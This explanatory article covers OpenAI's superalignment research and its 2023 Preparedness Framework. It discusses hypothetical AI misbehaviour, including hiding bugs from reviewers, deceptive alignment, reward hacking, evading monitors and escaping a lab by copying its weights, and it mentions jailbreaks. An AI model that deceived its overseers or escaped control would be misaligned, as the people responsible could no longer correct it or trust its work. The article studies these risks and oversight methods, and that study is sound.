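# OpenAI's superalignment program and the risk categories of its Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2025

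## What were the two programs, and how did OpenAI divide safety work between them?

Superalignment was an OpenAI research program on how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and its team worked until May 2024. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for testing new models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether the company may release or further develop a model. OpenAI published the first version, a beta, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025.

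Both programs dealt with harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could kill or severely injure large numbers of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Existential risk is included. The superalignment researchers studied how people could keep control of AI smarter than they are, while the Preparedness team studied how much damage a given model could do in a given field, such as biology or hacking. These questions overlap, and in the second half of 2023 OpenAI described the boundary between them in several slightly inconsistent ways.

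### Basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. When a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails its tests, an aligned assistant fixes the program. Misalignment is a failure to pursue what was intended, such as when the assistant deletes the tests so that nothing fails. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm. The model may be doing exactly what its user wants, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand emails that convincingly imitate a bank's.

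A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a web browser and writing a program that exploits it. A propensity is something a model tends to do when it has the chance, such as using that exploit without being told to. Testers need to distinguish the two because they measure a capability by pushing the model to its best performance, and a high score doesn't show whether the model would act that way unprompted.

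A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has promised to act. For example, a company might promise to add protections before it releases any model that could guide an amateur in making a biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely even though the capability remains, such as training a model to refuse requests for attack code. Refusals help against a malicious user but do little about a misaligned model that acts without a request. For that, a developer needs a different safeguard, such as a monitor that halts an AI agent when it tries to use a password it has no reason to use.

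### Sorting risk by cause and by domain

People who work on AI safety mainly sort risks by cause or by domain. The usual causes are a malicious user, a misaligned model, and wider social effects that nobody in particular intends, such as mass unemployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later used categories of this kind, describing "failure modes" whose risks range from harm to one person to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. Sorting by domain groups risks by the field in which the harm occurs or the capability behind it, such as biology, cybersecurity, or persuasion.

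A criminal gang could use a model to write malicious code that shuts down a hospital's computers. An AI agent with an unrelated task could cause the same shutdown on its own by breaking into the hospital's network to get more computing power. Sorting risks by cause classes the first case as misuse and the second as misalignment, while sorting by domain puts both under cybersecurity without distinguishing them.

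Grouping tests by domain works well because a tester can measure hacking skill without knowing who will direct it, but prevention depends on who that is. Refusals and account bans might have stopped the gang, but they would not have stopped the agent, which called for better training, tighter permissions or closer monitoring.

OpenAI's 2023 framework divided risks by domain into four categories. These were cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act, replicate and improve itself without people. Misalignment was not a separate category. OpenAI chose domains so that testers could fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow task) or tailor their prompts to draw out its worst behavior in one field, and so that specialists could build the tests for the field they know. A mitigation designed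 for one field also need not disrupt the rest of the company's work. OpenAI conceded that the categories interact, and that it had grouped some risks together for "operational efficiencies".

### From July to December 2023

OpenAI announced the superalignment program on 5 July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They argued that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision and would stop working on systems much smarter than people, because people would not be able to supervise them. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. Sutskever and Leike planned to build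 an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it help align its successors. The research included using AI systems to evaluate other AI systems and training misaligned models on purpose as a test.

Sutskever and Leike said the new team would add to existing efforts, rather than take them over, on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and overreliance. In a footnote, they explained that they had focused on superintelligence rather than AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) to stress a much higher level of capability. The team's remit was therefore limited to misalignment in a kind of system that did not yet exist.

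OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the second team, Preparedness, in October. Led by Aleksander Madry, the team was to track and forecast catastrophic risks from frontier models, meaning models more capable than the best existing ones. Two of the three main questions OpenAI set for this work concerned malicious people: how dangerous frontier systems are "when put to misuse", and what thieves might do with stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A public contest launched with the team asked for ideas on "catastrophic misuse prevention", and the winning entries covered subjects such as setting off a financial crisis, finding targets for blackmail and interfering with a patient's medication. But the team's list of risks to track also included autonomous replication and adaptation, which can be dangerous without any malicious person involved.

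Also in October, OpenAI wrote a paper for the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. The paper described how the company was carrying out the voluntary safety commitments it had made in July, and it presented the two teams side by side for the first time. The launch notice had promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy"; the summit paper called the planned document by its final name, the Preparedness Framework.

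On 6 December, Madry described the work to the Senate AI Insight Forum in Washington. Madry (2023) wrote in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* that the aim was to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions. He named four priority areas and a separate workstream for "unknown unknowns", risks the company might not yet realize it should track. The broader heading "model autonomy" replaced "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term used in October. The framework was still in development.

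OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. "We really need to have science," Madry told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The 27-page document set out four risk levels for each category and a procedure for decisions. A new internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, would review the evidence and advise the company's leadership, which would make the decisions. The board could overrule the leadership.

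### Who was to do what

In the summit paper, OpenAI (2023) divided safety work by the cause of the risk. It assigned the alignment of superintelligence to the Superalignment team and was creating Preparedness to address risks from "potential misuse of increasingly capable frontier models". Preparedness would track risks in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

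The last item, autonomous replication, fits awkwardly under misuse. A model that replicates autonomously copies itself to new machines and obtains the money and computing power to keep running. Someone could release such a model deliberately, and the Preparedness Framework warns that autonomy lets people "run scaled misuse" that can adapt and evade attempts to shut it down. But it adds that autonomy is also a prerequisite for a model to steal its own weights, improve itself and acquire resources, which are the standard worries about a misaligned system.

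OpenAI had treated replication as a misalignment worry before either team existed. Before releasing GPT-4, it gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, to assess "risks from power-seeking behavior". The researchers tested whether the model could replicate and gather resources on its own. OpenAI reported in the same summit paper that the early versions were ineffective at the task, and that the researchers concluded the model was unlikely to be able to replicate itself. Because the test measured capability, it could not show whether GPT-4 had any tendency to seek power in this way.

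In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk dated 9 December, Madry (2023) again divided the work by cause, and more bluntly. He said that Safety Systems, an existing team, worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's own products, while Superalignment worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". That left Preparedness with bad people doing bad things with AI. On this account, every misaligned model belongs to Superalignment, whether or not it is superintelligent. Yet a few minutes later Madry named model autonomy among the four risks Preparedness would grade.

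When OpenAI released the framework, it also divided safety work by the maturity of the model. Safety Systems would deal with current models such as ChatGPT, Preparedness with frontier models, and Superalignment with superintelligent ones. This division appears in material OpenAI published alongside the framework but not in the framework itself, though it is often taken to be part of it. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported the division from that material, and The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes the same split and includes OpenAI's graphic of the teams. The framework presents the three teams only as partners, with Preparedness running the evaluations and calling on Safety Systems, Superalignment and others to recommend mitigations.

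Dividing safety work by the cause of a problem and dividing it by the maturity of the model can assign the same problem to different teams. Suppose that in 2024 OpenAI had trained a frontier model, well short of superintelligence, that deceived its testers. The problem would have belonged to Superalignment by cause but to Preparedness by the model's maturity, and Preparedness had organized its work around what people might do with a model. The Preparedness Framework did include relevant tests, with evaluations of deception under persuasion and evaluations of autonomous replication under model autonomy, but these mostly measured ability. Its template for reporting results, for example, includes a sample entry that the model "cannot reward hack", meaning that it cannot exploit flaws in the way a task is scored. The entry does not cover propensity, which is whether a model that could do so would.

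Only one sentence in the framework directly addresses propensity. For a model at the highest risk level, OpenAI required "dependable evidence" that it was aligned well enough not to start tasks of that level of danger without explicit instruction. The sentence includes no method for obtaining this evidence and names no team to supply it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, later called the sentence "extremely frustrating" because OpenAI had not stated how it would obtain the evidence or how much assurance would be enough. The same critic granted that the condition, taken literally, would nearly guarantee safety, but thought it hard to meet and doubted that OpenAI took it seriously. A misaligned model below the highest risk level did not trigger the condition.

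Several points can be made in OpenAI's defense. The Superalignment team planned to align a roughly human-level automated researcher first, so it could hardly have put off every problem with systems short of superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike also expected to study many of the problems on existing models, and members of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined them. OpenAI wrote in December that Preparedness would "work with Superalignment on tracking emergent misalignment risks", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Madry said that people from all three teams would sit on the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft, which had to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability, already considered alignment explicitly.

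These arrangements make it likely that somebody at OpenAI would have looked at a misaligned frontier model. They do not settle which team was responsible for finding misalignment in a frontier model that was not yet superintelligent, or for saying that the model was not ready. Studying alignment on today's models is research, and a research team can do it well without having to clear a particular model for release. Preparedness did help decide whether models could be released, but its leader had described its subject as bad people.

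## How did the superalignment program divide the problem, and what did it find?

### Why the team expected human feedback to fail

Sutskever and Leike expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, to fail once people could no longer judge a model's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers wouldn't be able to tell reliably whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run.

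In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Jan Leike described what would go wrong with training on human feedback. The feedback trains a model to avoid mistakes that people notice. Developers hope the model learns not to write bugs, but the feedback is equally consistent with learning to avoid only the bugs that reviewers find. A model behaves the same way under either rule when people can check its work. The difference shows only in work they can't check, and by then the feedback has taught the model in detail what reviewers miss.

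Leike added that the method can make a model less truthful. A reviewer with a false belief rewards the model for repeating it. If reviewers know little biology, they can't reliably reward correct claims about it, so training may make the model less likely to make those claims.

In a footnote to its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI named two other assumptions that could fail: that models will still generalize well once people start using them, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. If the second assumption failed, better-informed reviewers would not be enough, because the model would be working against them.

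Leike did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and he thought the problem might be beyond anyone alive today. So the team first aimed to build an automated researcher only about as capable as the best human ones. It was meant to align a slightly more capable successor, which would then help align the next model, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike expected models that could do machine learning research to arrive whether or not OpenAI built them. He wanted a way to make such a model trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment work. An untrustworthy one could recommend methods that looked good but didn't work, and so help itself or later systems gain power. He said it wasn't the team's job to train an AI to be a very good machine learning researcher, though many readers had understood the announcement that way.

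This plan also explains the size of the computing budget, much of which would eventually go to running the automated researchers. The promised fifth covered the hardware OpenAI had at the time and the hardware it had ordered, and Leike said the company had set it aside for the problem rather than for his team alone. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he put the deadline at mid-2027 and said he particularly wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little work on alignment. OpenAI would consider the team successful only if its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

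### Three steps and five strands

The announcement divides the work into three steps: train the automated researcher, validate the result, and stress test the whole procedure. These steps cover five areas of research.

Scalable oversight and generalization both concern training. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. This is meant to keep reviewers from approving bad work because its flaws are too hard to find. The idea relies on the fact that confirming a bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding every bug in a program. Leike cited an earlier OpenAI experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries. He wanted to run experiments comparing several more elaborate schemes, including debates between two AI systems in front of a human judge.

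Generalization research studies how a model extends what it learned on tasks people can check to tasks they can't. The model can fail by learning the wrong behavior from its feedback, such as hiding bugs instead of avoiding them, even if every piece of feedback was correct.

OpenAI named robustness and automated interpretability as its methods of validation. Robustness work automates the search for problematic behavior. It addresses models that behave well on ordinary requests but badly on unusual ones. The familiar example in 2023 was the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into doing what its developers trained it not to do. Wiblin gave the example of a model that refuses to help with a crime unless the request is part of a play.

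Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, addresses the case where a misaligned model passes every test of its behavior. Leike described his task as telling apart a system that truly wants to help from one that pretends to while people are watching. Because the evidence could be anywhere in a very large network, the team wanted to automate the inspection. In a first attempt, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain each of roughly 300,000 neurons, the basic computing units, in the much smaller GPT-2. They found a neuron that responds to Canada-related concepts, but Leike conceded that the explanations were on average not very good. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short explanation can't cover.

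The stress test has one strand, adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the other techniques catch them. If an inspection finds no deception, the model may be honest or the inspection may be poor. Researchers can tell which only if they have tried the inspection on a model they know to be deceptive. Leike suggested training a model to secretly run a Python function that does nothing. The deception would be harmless, and researchers could easily measure whether their monitoring caught it. He warned that such work needs great care, since it could accidentally create the kind of system it is supposed to guard against.

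The announcement thus sorts the work by stage of a training pipeline, and can be read only partly as sorting it by source of failure. Scalable oversight and generalization do address different sources: a model can go wrong because its feedback was wrong or because it learned the wrong thing from good feedback. Leike treated jailbreaks as a generalization problem, because the model has evidently learned some rule other than "don't do bad things". The other strands are ways of finding failures that have already happened. Researchers could detect the same deceptive model through an odd answer to a rare prompt or through a pattern in its internal activity.

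Sorting by stage, unlike sorting by source, separates training from validation. Leike compared this separation to the machine learning rule against training a model on its test data. If an interpretability tool finds signs that a model is plotting against its developers, and they train the model until the signs disappear, they may only have taught it to plot in a way the tool can't detect. Developers therefore need to keep some of their methods out of training, whatever kind of failure those methods detect.

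### Weak-to-strong generalization

The generalization strand produced its main result in December 2023. Nobody could run experiments on people supervising superhuman models, because no relevant ones existed, so Burns and colleagues substituted a small language model for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model. They then measured how much of the large model's ability the small one could bring out.

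For each task they trained three models. They first trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, which gave them a set of labels containing the small model's errors. They then trained a large model, the "strong student", on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called this result the strong ceiling. They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

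performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small supervisor model gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 80%, and the same student trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has gained 20 of a possible 30 points, so it has recovered 0.67 of the gap. The value is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers.

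It wasn't obvious that the student would do better than its supervisor, because training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels, and it might simply copy the errors. But a large model has already learned a great deal from text. The researchers reasoned that the labels might only need to indicate which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teach it the task.

They tested this on GPT-4-family base models, which are trained only to predict text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they converted into two-way choices. The second was chess puzzles, in which a model had to name the best move in a given position. The third was reward modeling, in which a model predicts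 which of several ChatGPT answers a person will prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs close in size | Higher recovery, especially for large students, by training through models of intermediate size |
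| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more, by first training on the text of the conversations |

The largest improvement came on the language datasets, where Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, and on some datasets it had little effect or made results worse.

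The chess result is the most relevant to the superalignment plan because the experiment was a small version of aligning one generation of AI and using it to align the next. To help a small model supervise a much larger one, the researchers put two models of intermediate size between them, and each model in the chain labeled examples for the next. The method worked well for chess but produced only small gains in early trials on the language datasets and none in reward modeling. The researchers concluded that the simple form of this method wouldn't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

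Reward modeling gave the worst results, and it is the task closest to how companies align their models. The extra training in the table used the conversations and candidate answers but left out people's preferences, so the student became familiar with the material without seeing the correct labels. By also stopping training at the best possible moment, the researchers reached 30% to 40%. They called this cheating because finding that moment required the correct labels, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not train an assistant against one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model with some remaining errors would remain reliable when another model is trained to score well on it.

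The reason the student succeeded matters as much as how well it did, because it determines whether the result would carry over to people supervising superhuman models. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved early in training, then got worse as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Larger students nonetheless copied those errors less than smaller ones did. The researchers suspected that the kind of error mattered, so they tested made-up sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student could learn to ignore random errors, but it gained little over its supervisor when it could easily predict the errors.

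In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's guess into each question, so that copying it took no skill. The average recovery on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with simple training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a superhuman model trained on a vast amount of human writing would probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including when the supervisor would be wrong. The main experiments may therefore have made the problem look easier than it will be.

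Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and gave another reason for caution. Their models had read text in which people perform tasks like the ones in the tests, but a superhuman model will have no examples of superhuman work to read, so its abilities may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had never seen a classification label. The newer models still recovered about half the gap, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen similar answers.

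An appendix lists what an alignment plan based on these methods would have to assume. The gap between supervisor and student might have to be no more than about ten-thousandfold in effective computing power. Somewhat superhuman models would have to exist for long enough to help before much more powerful ones arrived. The plan would also assume that base models won't be deceptively aligned, meaning they won't behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The researchers did not claim these assumptions were true, and said people should test them or prepare for them to fail. The last assumption limits what the experiments can show about the program's central worry, because the student in these tests had no reason to hide its ability or mislead its supervisor.

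OpenAI released the paper together with Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program to fund outside research on the same problems. Later theoretical work has made the limits suggested by the experiments more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error and on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. According to this analysis, the weak supervisor must itself be accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train on its labels for too long. For tasks with a numerical answer, the analysis shows that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's quality limits the student, generalization can't replace scalable oversight, and developers would still have to improve human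 feedback.

### CriticGPT and scalable oversight

The scalable oversight team published its main result in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dissolved the wider superalignment team. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticize code. The model, CriticGPT, receives a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that may be wrong and explains the possible problem with each.

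To train a critic, the researchers needed code with known errors. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each new bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the same program. Using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and then used it to train CriticGPT.

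Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than the model. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They noted that some other people could surely beat the model.

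CriticGPT also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A reviewer who trusts it could mark correct code as wrong. Reviewers working with CriticGPT made both mistakes less often than CriticGPT alone, while finding a similar number of real bugs. They also wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without help. This fits the purpose of scalable oversight, which is to improve human judgment rather than replace it.

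The researchers then tried the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code, that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged something. Even so, it shows that OpenAI's training data contained errors that people had missed and that an AI system could help them see.

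McAleese and colleagues did not show that using critics in training leads to a better-aligned model. To test this directly, they would have had to train one model with the help of critics and another without it, then compare the two, which they considered too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. The test programs were also short, while real software errors can span many files.

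This experiment also differed in a larger way from the problem the program was set up to solve, because a contractor could check a critique against a written description of the bug. Leike had suggested a way to investigate cases where no such description exists. One copy of a model learns to classify programs as buggy or clean, and another describes every bug it can find. If the classifier flags a program and the critic reports no bugs, the model may contain information about the bug that it isn't giving users. CriticGPT's headline results compare it with human reviewers, so they can't show whether it left out problems it could detect.

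### Sparse autoencoders and the validation step

The interpretability researchers also published a large result in June 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. The explanations of GPT-2's neurons had been spoiled because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. To address this problem, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a second network to translate GPT-4's internal activity into units that a person might understand (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

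At each point in a text, GPT-4 represents what it has processed as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from the few entries that remain. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will stand for one recognizable concept. If x is the original list, the autoencoder computes:

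z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_pre is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Earlier methods kept the number of active latents low by adding a penalty to the training objective, which also shrank all the values toward zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this by choosing k directly.

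The team trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Large autoencoders tend to waste most of their capacity because many latents stop responding to any input. In the team's tests, this happened to up to 90% of latents without countermeasures, but to only 7% in the largest autoencoder, which used them.

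To measure how much information the autoencoder lost, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Its ability to predict text fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, but that measure uses deleting the layer's activity altogether as its baseline, so almost any reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more relevant to safety because a developer searching for a hidden plan needs to know how much of the model's activity the autoencoder misses.

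Gao and colleagues also reported that many of the latents were hard to interpret, and that a large fraction of the activity they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to a single concept. They had used passages of only 64 tokens, perhaps too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear. They listed detecting anomalies and steering a model's behavior as possible applications for later study. The work let researchers inspect a frontier model at a larger scale than anyone at OpenAI had managed with neurons, but it didn't test whether the inspection could find a misaligned model.

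Adversarial testing was supposed to provide that test. None of the papers on weak-to-strong generalization, CriticGPT and sparse autoencoders included a model trained to deceive its developers. The closest was the CriticGPT work, in which human contractors designed bugs to slip past an AI critic. McAleese and colleagues left training models to insert realistic bugs for later work. OpenAI studied covert misbehavior in its models with Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, only after the superalignment team had ended.

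### Can people rely on AI to align AI?

The most common objection to the plan was that people who don't know how to solve alignment might not be able to tell whether an automated researcher's advice on it is any good. The advice might be mistaken, or a misaligned system might give bad advice on purpose. Wiblin raised this objection with Leike in the 80,000 Hours interview.

Leike answered that evaluating a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. A person can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one, and anyone watching a soccer match can see who won. Computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Leike thought that people often recognize valuable research results they could not have produced.

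Leike's examples support the plan less than they seem to, because success in them is easy to check. A soccer match has a final score, and a proposed solution to a mathematical puzzle either works or doesn't. An alignment method for a more capable model has no such test until people use the model, and Burns and colleagues warned that a single failure with a superintelligent system could be catastrophic. Leike also conceded in the interview that people aren't very good at evaluating research. Some scientists' fake results have gone undetected for decades. Evaluation can be easier than generation and still be too hard for people to do reliably, particularly when the author of the research is trying to mislead them.

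Leike also argued that the system to be evaluated would be about as capable as a good human researcher, so it would have fewer ways to fool people than a superintelligence. It would be asked to propose a way to align the next model, not a complete solution. People would examine and publish the proposal instead of putting it straight into use, and automated tools would monitor the system while it worked. If the methods improved the alignment of each new model, researchers would have some evidence that the approach was working.

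These replies make the plan more plausible, but they depend on the research the plan was meant to produce. Wiblin asked what would happen if a million AI workers reported to each human, who couldn't read everything they wrote. Leike said the team was trying to solve this problem through scalable oversight and generalization. CriticGPT is modest evidence that AI can help people evaluate AI, at least when the work is a short program and the critic has no incentive to mislead. The weak-to-strong results are an encouraging sign for imperfect supervision, but the researchers assumed that the model would not be deceptive, and deception is what critics of the plan worry about most.

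Leike agreed that deception was the central difficulty. He said he was much more worried about measuring precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, because he didn't think anyone would want to deploy a system they knew was misaligned. On this view, the plan depends most on validation and stress testing. But the program's strongest published results were on training, and its main interpretability paper described a tool that researchers had not yet tried on a misaligned model.

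Wiblin raised another objection, asking whether a model might learn to escape the laboratory and cause enormous damage before it became useful for alignment research. Leike thought it more likely that useful models would come first, but he was very uncertain and wanted developers to measure models' ability to escape. He said ordinary computer security could make escape harder for a while, but developers would eventually have to show that the model wasn't trying to escape.

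Leike planned to publish what the team had tried and argue for slowing down if the four years passed without a solution while models kept getting more powerful. He did not expect to make that decision himself. OpenAI reviewed the safety of its models before releasing them, and its board had the final say.

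## How did the 2023 Preparedness Framework rate models?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's testers were to rate each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical in four tracked categories: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI described the categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A high rating in one category was enough to restrict a model's release, whatever its other ratings.

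### What each level meant

Persuasion covered a model's power to change what people believe or do. The thresholds for the other three categories were roughly these:

| Level | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Model Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation | Is about as useful as a textbook or search engine | Takes single actions when explicitly told to |
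| Medium | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or handles well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial codebase |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat | Does open-ended, novel machine learning work on a real company codebase that would be a significant step toward self-improvement |
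| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a goal alone | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or makes one from start to finish without people | Survives and replicates at a profit with minimal instruction, copies its own weights out past current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

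The CBRN risk level is higher when a model can help less skilled people and when the threats are newer. OpenAI considered help for experts a limited danger because experts already know most of what they need. It treated even a weak new threat as a warning, since vaccines and other defenses against new threats are poor or don't exist.

The definitions contain very few numbers. They don't specify how many attempts a model may make or how often it must succeed, so a test score alone could not determine a rating. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

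Model Autonomy was the broadest category. It combined working through a long task, acquiring money or servers, writing software, improving AI systems, replicating, and escaping from OpenAI's computers. OpenAI expected these abilities to arrive together because it thought a model able to replicate and survive would probably also be able to make plans across many fields. But they can also arrive separately, since a model might write excellent training code and still be unable to rent a server. In April 2025 OpenAI separated them, tracking self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and replication to what *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called Research Categories.

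All the Model Autonomy definitions describe what a model can do. The definition of low includes the phrase "if explicitly instructed," but OpenAI's explanation is about the simplicity of the work, which consists of single steps with predictable results, rather than the model's initiative. A model able to copy its own weights to another computer would be rated critical whether or not it ever tried to.

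### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice by running the same tests on two versions of it. The pre-mitigation version had no safety measures, and testers were supposed to make it as dangerous as they could, using tailored prompts and fine-tuning for a particular kind of misuse. The post-mitigation version included protections such as refusals. If the unprotected version could guide a biology student through making a weapon, it would score high for CBRN. If the protected version could no longer do this, its score might fall to medium. OpenAI intended to test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

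Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after mitigation, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI repeated the development rule fourteen months later in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025).

A third rule required OpenAI to strengthen its security against theft if a model's pre-mitigation score was high in any category, or if the company forecast that it would be. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the protections that work inside ChatGPT.

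These rules left OpenAI some discretion. Releasing a model only to trusted customers could count as a mitigation, so a model that scored high without protections might still reach selected users. Work intended to make a model safer could continue even if the model was rated critical. "Deployment" meant release outside the company, so OpenAI could let its own staff use a model rated high, provided it met the security rule. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog ailabwatch, pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a December 2023 post, that the comparable policy of the AI company Anthropic counted internal use as deployment.

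In 2025 Stein-Perlman called the whole approach to mitigations "deeply confused". He wrote on ailabwatch that safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly, but that a determined user can get around them with a jailbreak. A low post-mitigation score might therefore show only that the testers hadn't tried hard enough. OpenAI partly anticipated this problem in the 2023 text, where it promised to look for the worst known case in the model with safeguards too. It did not describe how hard testers had to attack the safeguards before trusting a lower score.

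### The sentence on alignment

The framework has only one sentence on alignment, directly after the development rule. For models with critical pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that the model was "sufficiently aligned that it does not initiate 'critical'-risk-level tasks unless explicitly instructed". If a model could break into any software in the world, for example, OpenAI would have needed evidence that it would not start such an attack on its own.

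The condition depends on the pre-mitigation rating, so OpenAI would still have needed the evidence even if it had taught the model to refuse hackers' requests. An attack that the model carried out on a user's orders would not have violated the condition; OpenAI addressed that danger through its rules on release and security. The sentence's position suggests that OpenAI could not develop such a model further without the evidence, but OpenAI didn't specify what would happen if it was missing.

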